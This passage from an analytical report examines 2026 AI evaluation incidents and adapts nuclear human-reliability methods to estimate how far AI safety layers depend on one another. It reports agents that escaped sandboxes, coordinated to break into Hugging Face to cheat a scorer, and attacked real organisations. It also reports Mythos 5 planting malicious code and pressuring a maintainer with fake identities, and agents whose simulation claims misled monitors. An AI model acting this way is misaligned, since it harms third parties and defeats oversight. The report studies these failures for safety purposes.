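| 27 June | The security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that it need not stop |
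| 5 July | A shared service had crashed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | They took it offline and closed the routes they had found; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The security tool detected unusual activity again | They investigated, found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and stopped ExploitGym |

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, a day after the restart, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

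Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it.

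This account is independent evidence of how large the incident was, but it concentrates on the week from 7 to 13 July and does not cover OpenAI's earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. Only OpenAI has given an account of the decisions that staff made on 27 June and 7 July.

### An alert that reached people

The detection layer worked on 27 June. The tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the right evaluation and found the message board. The failure came afterwards, when people had to decide what the alert meant.

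OpenAI doesn't explain why the staff on call let the run continue. They may have thought that the sandbox would contain the agents whatever they did, which would be a presence effect. But an agent told to hack something will naturally scan the network, so the alert may have looked like a sign that the test was going well. The staff may also have been unsure whether they could stop another team's research. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who can pause an activity when a model misbehaves, which suggests that this was unclear at the time.

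By 5 July the activity was clearly not a normal test, and OpenAI took the service offline that day. But the leaders in charge of detection and response didn't know about the message board, which responders had found eight days earlier. Similarly, before the Challenger launch, the director of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center didn't know how many engineers objected.

The restart on 7 July looks more like risk compensation, because a repair had just made the environment seem safer. OpenAI's repair closed the routes that agents had used but didn't change the agents' tendency to search for new ones. The evaluations then resumed without auto-review or the other production safeguards. It is not on record whether staff thought the repair made those safeguards unnecessary or never considered adding them.

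OpenAI later ran auto-review on records of the incident. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI also says the monitor it now uses to read agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Both results come from the company's own tests on an incident it already understood, so the tools could do worse on an unfamiliar one.

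A monitor that alerts people also depends on how they respond. If it detects nine in ten escapes but staff let half of the flagged runs continue, as they did on 27 June, the monitor and staff together fail to stop 55 per cent of escapes. Auto-review has an advantage because it can block some actions without waiting for a person to decide.

### A test environment that was not sealed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have had internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of real organisations in six of these runs, which made up three incidents.

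All three incidents happened in test environments run by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for several AI developers. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did have access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, and says neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed the runs in July.

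Anthropic had switched off its usual classifiers and monitoring for the same reason as OpenAI, to measure what the model could do. It says that doing so is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", but nobody had confirmed that the environment was sealed. According to Anthropic, either company could have tested the routes to the internet beforehand, watched the logs as the tests ran or read the transcripts more thoroughly.

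A month later, Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It had spent the spring strengthening its security and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but it says this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Anthropic's first account says that a test network full of fictional companies can seem harmless because nothing in it is real, which is a possible reason for the neglect. This is the closest either developer comes to saying that containment made other precautions seem unnecessary, but Anthropic offers it as a general observation, not as a report of what its staff thought.

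Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also says the internet access was unintentional. It says developers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, and a round of testing involves at least thousands of simulations. Some tests include internet access on purpose because real attackers use it, so staff couldn't assume that every environment should be sealed. Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers, which suggests the two companies had no clear written agreement about the connection or who should check it.

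In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, described the cause as a configuration mistake, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. A company working alone can easily make such a mistake. Anthropic also found configuration errors in its own internal sandboxes, though none led to a break-in. A misunderstanding between two companies is closer to diffusion of responsibility, because each may have left the check to the other. Claude's instructions show that Anthropic believed the environment was sealed, but not whether Anthropic would have checked more carefully if it had built the environment itself.

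Several developers relied on Irregular, so its error left them without the same safety layer. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that its models had reached the internet from one of Irregular's environments and broken into a real website. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Meta was also affected, and that Irregular was criticized for not saying how many incidents there were in total.

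In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It also withdrew its earlier suggestion that the models had attacked real targets because they honestly believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks they tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real.

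### A test with the internet switched on

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a similar test on 25 July but gave the agents internet access on purpose. It too had switched off the models' cyber classifiers. OpenAI reports that AISI found 19 events in which agents went beyond what the test allowed, two of them involving an OpenAI model. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

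AISI found the problem in three days, while the January incident at Irregular went unnoticed for about seven months. A presence effect could explain the difference, since people who know a connection is open have good reason to watch it, while people who think it is closed may see no need. But AISI may instead have had better monitoring, or its agents may have been easier to notice. By late July, anyone running such a test had also heard about the Hugging Face incident.

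AISI's test ran without classifiers and with internet access, so it relied heavily on the model's own training to prevent harm. That training did not stop Anthropic's Mythos 5 from trying to plant malicious code in a real software project and inventing fake identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI and Anthropic published reviews of the case in October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

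These figures describe one carefully chosen moment, so they aren't miss rates for safety training in general. They do show that a developer may know little about one layer until the others are gone. Anthropic says its pre-release tests had not revealed that Mythos 5 could misbehave this badly.

### Alerts that reviewers discount

Irregular says it missed the break-ins because they were hard to pick out in its logs, a reason unrelated to trust in other layers. Logs from a hacking test are full of attacks that the model is supposed to make, and existing monitoring tools flag most of those attacks. Real escapes occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

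The earlier model of alarm thresholds shows how much this rarity can matter. Suppose a checker can tell good cases from bad as well as the one in the main example (d′ = 2), and 1 run in 10,000 is a real escape. If missing an escape is as bad as 100 false alarms, her best threshold is 3.3, and she misses 90 per cent of escapes. If it is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, her best threshold is 1.0, and she misses 16 per cent.

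A reviewer could therefore dismiss most real escapes without thinking about any other layer. But if she trusts the sandbox, she will think escapes are even rarer, and perhaps that ignoring an alert will do little harm. Both beliefs raise her threshold for acting on an alert. An outsider who sees only that she closed the alert can't tell how much her trust in the sandbox contributed to the decision, compared with the nature of the test.

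Reading a sample of runs would not have helped much either. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only afterwards. If it had sampled 1 run in 20, there would have been a 26 per cent chance of including at least one of the six runs Anthropic first found.

An agent's written reasoning can also persuade reviewers that are language models. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read transcripts after a run has finished, on the three incidents it had studied most closely. They caught two but missed the one in which Mythos 5 published malicious software. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. METR's researchers had the same problem when they used AI to analyse the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots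 went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. This could easily produce failure dependence, because the written reasoning that leads an agent to disregard its safety training can also mislead the monitor.

Anthropic reports that its human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use for longer than they should have been. The company trains Claude partly on automatically scored tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, in which the model earns a reward for success. A badly designed environment can reward cheating. Automated monitors flag suspicious environments, and a person then decides whether each flag is right.

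The problems these reviewers were looking for weren't rare. When Anthropic stopped changing its environments for about a month in April 2026 to overhaul them, it found problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use. Overwork is a better explanation than rarity for the dismissed flags, because by that spring Anthropic was producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them. Reviewers may also have expected later tests to catch any bad habits that a model picked up, but Anthropic doesn't say so. It also doesn't give the number of flags they dismissed or the share of those dismissals that were correct. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers wanted stronger evidence or weren't looking closely.

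Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments to see how they would affect it. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations, but the company suspects that the flaws it failed to remove contributed to the July incidents. If so, a dismissed flag in training made the model less reliable in the tests where its training was one of the few safety layers left.

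### Eleven months without a classifier

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

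The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the classifier's blocking and its logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. Vetting the contractors should have been a separate layer, but Anthropic left it to outside suppliers, many of which could not have screened out a dangerous applicant. The classifier and the log review were missing and the vetting was weak, but a planner who multiplied the miss rates of all three would have wrongly calculated a tiny risk.

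Anthropic later had a model search the conversations for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and 30 of the test conversations, and found no clear misuse. They relied on the model to choose what to read, so they may have missed misuse it didn't flag. But the search makes it unlikely that many contractors were exploiting the gap.

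Nothing in this account suggests that anyone became careless because another layer existed. The suppliers may not have known about the classifiers. The case fits Rasmussen's point about hidden faults better, because the fault disabled the log that would have revealed it. A second failure on the same platforms shows how much detection matters. Some contractors had obtained access to models they weren't supposed to use, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The access stayed open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip.

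The gap led Anthropic to overestimate its protection. Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms in its first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the classifiers were still off. It has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed that month from "very low" to "low". If managers used the February rating when deciding what to release, they could have made those decisions as though the missing classifier were working, but The Next Web doesn't report that this happened.

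### Did safeguards lead to bolder releases?

No developer publishes what it would have released without a particular safeguard, so we can't directly tell whether the safeguard made managers bolder about releasing models. The evidence has to come from the policies and decisions that are public.

Some of these policies openly base access to a model partly on its safeguards. Anthropic makes Claude Fable 5 generally available with classifiers that block prohibited cyber requests, but limits Mythos 5, which runs without those classifiers, to approved organisations.

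Safeguards can also reduce how much developers need to learn from tests before releasing a model. In February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. According to the system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, this classification was a precaution. Applying strong safeguards without proof that a model needs them is cautious, but it also lets the company launch the model before establishing how dangerous it is, so any error in the safeguards matters more.

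Developers can reasonably reply that safeguards are meant to make releasing models possible. Anthropic says it tests models' hacking abilities to design safeguards and "ultimately release models safely". A safeguard that never allowed a company to release anything would have little value to the company's customers.

But a wider release can outweigh the safeguard's gain. Suppose a company can either give a model without a classifier to a few partners, who make 10 dangerous requests a year, or add a classifier that misses 1 dangerous request in 100 and release the model to everyone. If the public makes 5,000 dangerous requests a year, 50 succeed, five times as many as with the partners. The release may still be worthwhile because millions of people get a useful model, but the company can't claim that the classifier has cut the danger to a hundredth.

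Anthropic has also changed some of its own limits. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may give attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Those models might well have met the old one. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models in 2026.

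In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This condition suggests that competition was the motive, and a company could make the same change even if it had no confidence in its other safety layers.

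Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organisations have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones, and have lowered safety thresholds for military AI as a result. They blame talk of an arms race and of speculative threats to humanity's existence. If they are right, thresholds can fall without risk compensation, although new safety methods may make a lower threshold easier to defend.

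### Pauses and withheld models

Developers also showed restraint in 2026, which is evidence against the idea that they offset every safety gain by taking more risk. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of learning to cheat. In April, it restricted access to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. After the July incidents, it paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage at Hugging Face. Both companies lost time that they could have spent competing.

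However, risk compensation theory also predicts that people will take more care when they feel less safe, as Swedish drivers may have done when their country switched sides of the road. Most of the pauses followed an incident. Even the security drive that Anthropic began in April came after it concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Better evidence against compensation would be a developer that added a strong layer, felt safer and still released no more than it had planned.

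The pauses also show that safety worries were delaying some work by 2026. At the end of August, for example, Anthropic was still keeping some training environments suspended until it had an updated classifier for them. Such delays are one of the conditions under which Trammell expects a new safeguard to encourage bolder deployment.

A model can be dangerous even if it is never released to the public. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and only a few of its staff used it. Anthropic also has a model it doesn't plan to release, known as Model 2. According to The Next Web, Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and has not been through all the tests Anthropic runs before a release. Keeping a model internal limits the public's access to it, but a company that feels safer as a result may test it less, which increases the risk from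 internal use.

### What outside reviewers could examine

An independent investigator could ask staff why they ignored an alert, but developers have usually limited what outsiders can study. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation and restricted it to the week of the attack. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) complained that OpenAI's own report contained little reflection on the company's decision-making and safety culture.

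METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, that Anthropic could have blocked publication, and that their review was relatively lightweight. Readers who see only that METR reviewed the report might assume that METR had investigated the company, much as QinetiQ's name made the Nimrod safety case look more thoroughly checked than it was. Unlike QinetiQ, METR's reviewers stated clearly what they had not done.

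Access has improved in some cases. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the Irregular incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to employees who may share confidential information. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood researchers found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of internal agents but had not verified the company's repairs. A developer can learn from such weaknesses how well a layer works, but investigators need evidence of what staff knew and thought at the time to determine whether they relied on it too much.

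| Event | What the published accounts establish | What would show reliance on another layer |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym continued after 27 June | Staff discounted an alert | On-call notes that give the sandbox as a reason to continue |
| OpenAI restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July | The production safeguards were still missing | An approval that treats the repaired sandbox as a reason not to add them |
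| Irregular's environment was open to the internet | Neither company made sure that it was sealed | Messages in which one company left the check to the other |
| Reviewers dismissed flags on training environments | Some of the flags were correct | Reviewers' notes saying that later tests would catch any problem |
| Classifiers did not cover contractors | One setting removed both blocking and logging | Evidence that somebody knew of the gap and accepted it because suppliers vetted their staff |

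OpenAI probably has the notes from 27 June, or could still ask the people who were on call. In August it said it was still reviewing how its staff respond when models misbehave in training and testing, and that some of the early signs could have led to an earlier response.

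## Putting behavioural dependence into a quantitative risk model

A company that has to decide on a release this month needs to know how much protection its safety layers give, before anyone can investigate why its staff once ignored an alert. That protection depends partly on the people who run the layers. Nuclear engineers have had this problem since the 1970s. They use probabilistic risk assessments to list the ways a reactor could have an accident and estimate how often each would happen. Many of those accidents require several people to fail one after another.

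### Five levels of dependence

The best-known method for estimating such failures is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote its handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the final version appeared in 1983. An analyst starts with p, the chance that a person fails at a task when no other task influences the result. If the previous task failed, the analyst replaces p with a higher figure that depends on how closely the two tasks are linked.

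Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that THERP's five equations are all versions of one formula:

miss rate after an earlier miss = a + (1 − a)·p

Here a is the degree of dependence. When a is 0, the earlier miss makes no difference, and when a is 1, the second person is certain to miss too. THERP has three levels in between. The table applies them to a stack of three layers that each miss a share p. In THERP, each task depends only on the one immediately before it, so the joint miss rate is p multiplied twice by the figure from the formula.

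| Dependence | a | Miss rate after an earlier miss | All three miss, p = 0.1 | All three miss, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | p | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.0021 | 0.000035 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.0052 | 0.00023 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + p)/2 | 0.030 | 0.0026 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Dependence matters much more for good layers. Moderate dependence makes the joint miss rate about five times what it would be under independence when p is 0.1, and about 230 times when p is 0.01. If a company cut the miss rate of all three layers tenfold, the joint rate would fall to a thousandth of its previous value under independence, but only to about a twenty-third under moderate dependence and a twelfth under high dependence. Under high dependence, adding even a nearly perfect layer only halves the joint rate.

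When two layers have the same miss rate, a equals the correlation between their failures, so the seven-layer jailbreak defence in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* can be placed roughly on THERP's scale. Its correlations range from 0.30, above the moderate level, to 0.75, above the high level. They show how much dependence a real stack can have, but they came mainly from the difficulty of the attacks, not from human behaviour.

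### How analysts choose a level

The NRC's 1980 draft of the handbook offers guidelines instead of fixed rules. Dependence rises when two tasks are close in time or space, when they serve the same function, and when the people doing them have similar training, status and responsibilities. The draft advises analysts who can't decide between two levels of dependence to choose the higher one.

The draft illustrates the levels of dependence with a man checking his own tax return. If he immediately adds up a column again in the same order, dependence is high. If he adds it from the bottom up, dependence is low, though he may misread a badly written 3 as an 8 both times. If he waits a day and starts over, his two sums are practically independent. But waiting won't help if he has misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, because he will probably misunderstand it again. Similarly, a second engineer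 who reads a code change the next day without her colleague's comments is less likely to repeat his slip, but both may misread the same unclear security rule.

Many American nuclear plants now choose a dependence level with software from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body. The analyst answers a series of questions about whether the same crew does both tasks, whether both rely on the same cues, how close together the tasks are, whether there are enough people and how much stress they are under. EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010) reproduces the questions. In the table, moving from low to high dependence raises the joint miss rate 14-fold for the weaker layers and 72-fold for the stronger ones.

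The evidence behind the five levels is thin. Swain and Guttmann first tried spacing them evenly, so that low dependence gave a miss rate of about 0.25 after an earlier miss, moderate 0.5 and high 0.75. They dropped that scale because the step from zero to low was too large. For two tasks that each fail once in 1,000 tries, moving from zero to low dependence would have raised the joint rate from one in a million to one in 4,000. The draft calls the replacement values "interim" and says analysts should use real data wherever they have any. More than four decades later, analysts still use the same values, and EPRI calls the basis for them "obscure".

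Yang and Park have begun to estimate a from experiments. They used records of about 15 students starting up a simulated reactor, and counted how often a student who failed one step also failed a later one. Their formula is

a = (m − w·k) / (w·(1 − k))

where w is the number of people who failed the first step, m is the number who failed both, and k is the miss rate without dependence. For the eight pairs of steps they list, a ranges from 20 to 100 per cent, so every estimate is above THERP's moderate level. But each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures. The lowest comes from five students who failed the first step, one of whom also failed the second, and with so few people the true share could be anywhere from about 1 to 72 per cent. All eight pairs also had at least one joint failure, and a list that leaves out pairs with none will overstate dependence.

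The same formula works on the laboratory experiments with shared checks if k is the miss rate of people who worked alone on the same cases. It gives 0.39 for Skitka's students with the automated aid, 0.22 for the circuit-board students who followed the robot, and about 0.06 for the second inspectors in Cymek's letter search. The results range from low to nearly high dependence, and the first two suggest that "moderate" is not a pessimistic guess for a person who follows a reliable machine.

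### Floors and independence rules

Even careful analysts can get absurdly small numbers when they multiply the probabilities of several human errors. The NRC's 2005 guide to good practice therefore suggests that the joint probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence should not go below about 1 in 100,000 unless the analyst can justify a lower figure. The guide's reason is that rare events outside the model, such as a heart attack, could stop people from acting.

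Applied to AI, the floor would change only very low estimates. It would raise Dung and Mai's figure for ten independent techniques from one in ten billion to one in 100,000. It would not change CivicShield's 0.045 per cent chance of bypassing four layers, which is already 45 times the floor. The floor comes from control rooms where crews train regularly and follow written procedures, so it is probably too low for a reviewer who approves code between other jobs.

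Nuclear companies don't agree on the right floor. In seven responses to an informal EPRI survey, some utilities used no floor for joint failures, while others used values between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 2 million. EPRI proposed 1 in 100,000 for actions with low dependence and 1 in a million for very low dependence, with no floor if the actions meet its criteria for independence. It warned that a floor can distort decisions. In one NRC inspection programme, the floor had moved events that would otherwise have counted as very low risk into a more serious category. A floor also stands for unknown causes, so managers can't use it to work out what to fix.

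Chemical companies use a stricter test in layer of protection analysis. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, set out the method in a 2001 book. An analyst estimates how often an initial fault occurs and multiplies that by each layer's probability of failure. If pressure in a tank rises dangerously once in ten years, an operator misses the alarm one time in ten and a relief valve fails one time in 100, the tank would be expected to burst about once in 10,000 years. But the analyst may count a layer only if it can stop the accident by itself, works independently of the initial fault and the other layers, and can be audited. If two layers share a sensor or an operator, the analyst normally counts only one.

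This rule would remove a lot of double-counting at AI companies. OpenAI's four monitoring stages and the reviewers behind them would count as one layer, and a second classifier built from the same model as the first might get no credit. The rule is crude because it treats every partly dependent layer as useless, but the analyst doesn't have to guess a level of dependence.

### What these methods leave out

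An engineer who reviews every change herself, using her own screen and judgement, would probably pass the independence test. The analyst would then multiply her standalone miss rate by the classifier's, even if she had started skimming changes once the classifier was installed. The requirement to audit each layer could fix this, but only if the auditor measures her miss rate with the classifier running.

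THERP doesn't capture the presence effect either. Suppose the classifier and the engineer each miss one dangerous change in ten, with moderate dependence between them. Under THERP's equations, she misses 23 per cent of the changes that the classifier missed and 8.6 per cent of those it caught, which leaves her overall miss rate at 10 per cent. An analyst who chose moderate dependence to represent a complacent engineer would therefore be assuming that she reads more reliably whenever the classifier works, whereas complacency makes her miss more changes in both groups.

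Swain and Guttmann observed in their draft that success on a first task might make people overconfident and so more likely to fail the second. They classed this as negative dependence and left it out because they thought it was rare in nuclear plants. Herberger and Boring note that THERP does not consistently cover the full range of probabilistic dependence, which includes negative values. But adding negative dependence would not fully capture the presence effect, which raises the engineer's miss rate whether the classifier succeeds or fails.

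In the NRC's newer method, IDHEAS, analysts examine how a first failure changes the circumstances of the next task, for example by leaving less time for it. NRC guidance has them check first whether two failures are independent or completely dependent, and analyse the cases in between only if neither applies. The method ties the estimate to a cause that someone could address. But the analysis still starts from a failure, and the presence effect can occur without one.

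Layer of protection analysis includes exposure, because the analyst has to enter how often danger arises. However, an analyst who compares the plant with and without a layer will usually enter the same frequency both times. If the company runs the plant harder because of the new layer, the frequency for the plant with the layer should be higher.

### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are assumptions. An engineer reviews every code change that an AI agent writes, and she misses a tenth of the dangerous ones. The company adds a classifier that also misses a tenth, so its planner claims a joint miss rate of 0.01.

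Suppose the engineer becomes less careful because of the classifier, and her overall miss rate doubles to 0.2. That is a little less than the increase in the circuit-board experiment. Suppose also that dependence is moderate. She then misses (1 + 6 × 0.2)/7, or 0.314, of the changes that the classifier missed, and the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.314 = 0.031. Finally, suppose the company feels safer and lets the agent work on twice as many projects, which doubles the number of dangerous changes.

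| Situation | Dangerous changes | Joint miss rate | Changes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Planner's claim | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |
| With the presence effect | 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 |
| With moderate dependence as well | 1,000 | 0.031 | 31 |
| With doubled exposure as well | 2,000 | 0.031 | 63 |

The planner claimed a 90 per cent reduction, but the company gets 37 per cent. If exposure grew 3.2 times instead of doubling, there would be no reduction.

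The planner can't blame all of the shortfall on behaviour. Even if the engineer had stayed just as careful and exposure had not grown, moderate dependence alone would have let 23 dangerous changes through instead of 10. The company could therefore have stopped at most 77 more changes than before. It stopped 37 more, so the behavioural offset is a little over half. The offset is larger if some of the dependence arises because the engineer trusts the classifier's green ticks.

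The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their values in the example.

| Input | Favourable value | Change in harm | Unfavourable value | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's overall miss rate | 0.1 | −54% | 0.3 | −20% |
| Dependence | Low | −52% | High | +20% |
| Growth in exposure | None | −69% | Threefold | −6% |

The classifier cuts harm by 86 per cent if all three inputs take their favourable values, but nearly doubles it if all three take their unfavourable ones. Changing the level of dependence alone can turn a gain into a loss, and that input also has the weakest supporting data.

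A better classifier leaves more room for error. If it missed 1 dangerous change in 100 and everything else stayed the same, exposure would have to grow 32-fold to erase the gain. But a better classifier may also make the engineer and her managers more relaxed, and the changes it still misses may be the hardest to spot. The planner should therefore check the old values for the engineer's miss rate and the dependence before using them with the new classifier.

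### Bringing in the organisation

The worked example takes the engineer's new miss rate as given. In *Human and Management Factors in Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (1996), Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Dean Murphy describe a method called SAM (system, action and management) for tracing such a figure back to management. The analyst first models how the technical system can fail, then the decisions and actions that affect those failures, and then the management policies that influence those decisions and actions.

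Suppose the engineer misses 10% of dangerous changes when she reads properly and 30% when she skims. If her manager judges her by how many reviews she closes, she skims half of them, and her average miss rate is 20%. If he stops counting, she skims a fifth of them, and the rate falls to 14%. A SAM analyst can therefore estimate the effect of a policy change before the company makes it, provided someone knows how the change would affect skimming.

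A single policy or condition often affects several layers. A Bayesian network can represent this because it specifies the probability of each variable given the variables that influence it. Suppose a company is rushing to meet a deadline 25% of the time. The engineer misses 50% of dangerous changes when the company is rushed and 10% otherwise. The classifier misses 25% when the company is rushed, because staff loosen it to clear the backlog, and 5% otherwise.

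On average, the engineer misses 0.2 and the classifier 0.1, as in the worked example. Multiplying these averages gives a joint miss rate of 0.02, but the true figure is

0.75 × 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.035

Almost nine-tenths of the joint failures happen in the rushed quarter. Neither layer affects the other, and at any given moment their failures are independent, so the dependence comes entirely from the deadline. A company in this position would gain most from postponing releases or adding a check during the rush.

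The company can also use the network to learn about one layer by testing another. If a tester plants one known bad change and the engineer misses it, the chance that the company is in its rushed state rises from 25 to 62.5 per cent, which raises the classifier's expected miss rate from 0.1 to 0.175.

Since 2021, EPRI has been developing a simpler way to model shared causes. Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, describe the result. Older methods made analysts examine thousands or even tens of thousands of combinations of human failures. In the new one, analysts look for a credible mechanism that could defeat a whole group of actions and write a short narrative of how it would happen. They then add the mechanism to the model as a separate event. If its probability is q, the joint miss rate of two layers is

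q + (1 − q)·m₁·m₂

At an AI company, the mechanism might be a belief that alarming activity during a hacking test is always part of the test. Suppose this belief makes both the on-call staff and the later reviewers dismiss 2 per cent of real escapes, and each group otherwise misses 10 per cent independently. Both groups would then miss the same escape about 3 per cent of the time. Halving their ordinary miss rates would lower that only to about 2.2 per cent, while correcting the belief would lower it to 1 per cent. The method also sets a small minimum level of dependence to cover mechanisms that nobody has thought of. Peer reviewers found no fundamental flaws in the method in April 2026, but they asked for better documentation of its technical basis.

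None of these calculations includes time. Mohaghegh, Kazemi and Mosleh add it in *Incorporating Organizational Factors into Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2009) by combining conventional risk models and Bayesian networks with system dynamics, the technique Ghaffarzadegan used to simulate guards. Their example is aircraft maintenance, where pressure and experience change over months and gradually alter how well technicians work.

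A classifier's benefit can shrink over time, as an invented example shows. Suppose the engineer's miss rate starts at 0.1 and moves a tenth of the remaining distance to 0.3 each month. Suppose also that the classifier leads managers to increase exposure by 5 per cent a month, and that dependence stays moderate. In the first month the classifier reduces harm by 77 per cent. After a year the reduction is 37 per cent, and from the twentieth month the company is worse off than it was without the classifier. Managers who still relied on an accurate launch test after two years would wrongly believe that the classifier was reducing harm.

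These methods need more inputs than THERP does, and most of those inputs would also be guesses. The Bayesian network for just two layers and one deadline already needs five numbers. If a company only wants to know whether to add a classifier, the simple calculation with a wide range is probably good enough. The organisational methods are worth the extra work for decisions about management, such as how to reward reviewers or how fast to expand.

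### Risk models for AI

Recent models of AI risk treat technical dependence more carefully than human behaviour. Dung and Mai look mainly for shared technical causes of failure, and CivicShield corrects its product only for similar technology. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that pays a red team to attack its safeguards. The developer estimates how much effort it takes to get past them, then uses that figure to estimate how much misuse they prevent.

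Attacking all the safeguards together removes the need to multiply their failure rates as if they were independent, because the result already includes any technical dependence between them. But as with any combined test, reviewers may be more careful than usual while it runs, and the estimate will go out of date if they become less careful later.

Some AI risk models also include exposure. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break cyberattacks into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The first two are part of exposure. To include its own response to a new safeguard in such a risk model, a developer could estimate how many more people would get access to its AI model because of the safeguard, and with what permissions.

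### Estimating the inputs

Seeded faults are the most direct way to measure an in-place miss rate, though a reviewer who knows about them may be more vigilant than usual. A company needs about 200 faults reviewed with the classifier and 200 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.2. At five faults a week in each group, that takes 40 weeks. Even a reviewer who catches all 50 faults in a shorter test could still have a miss rate of about 6 per cent.

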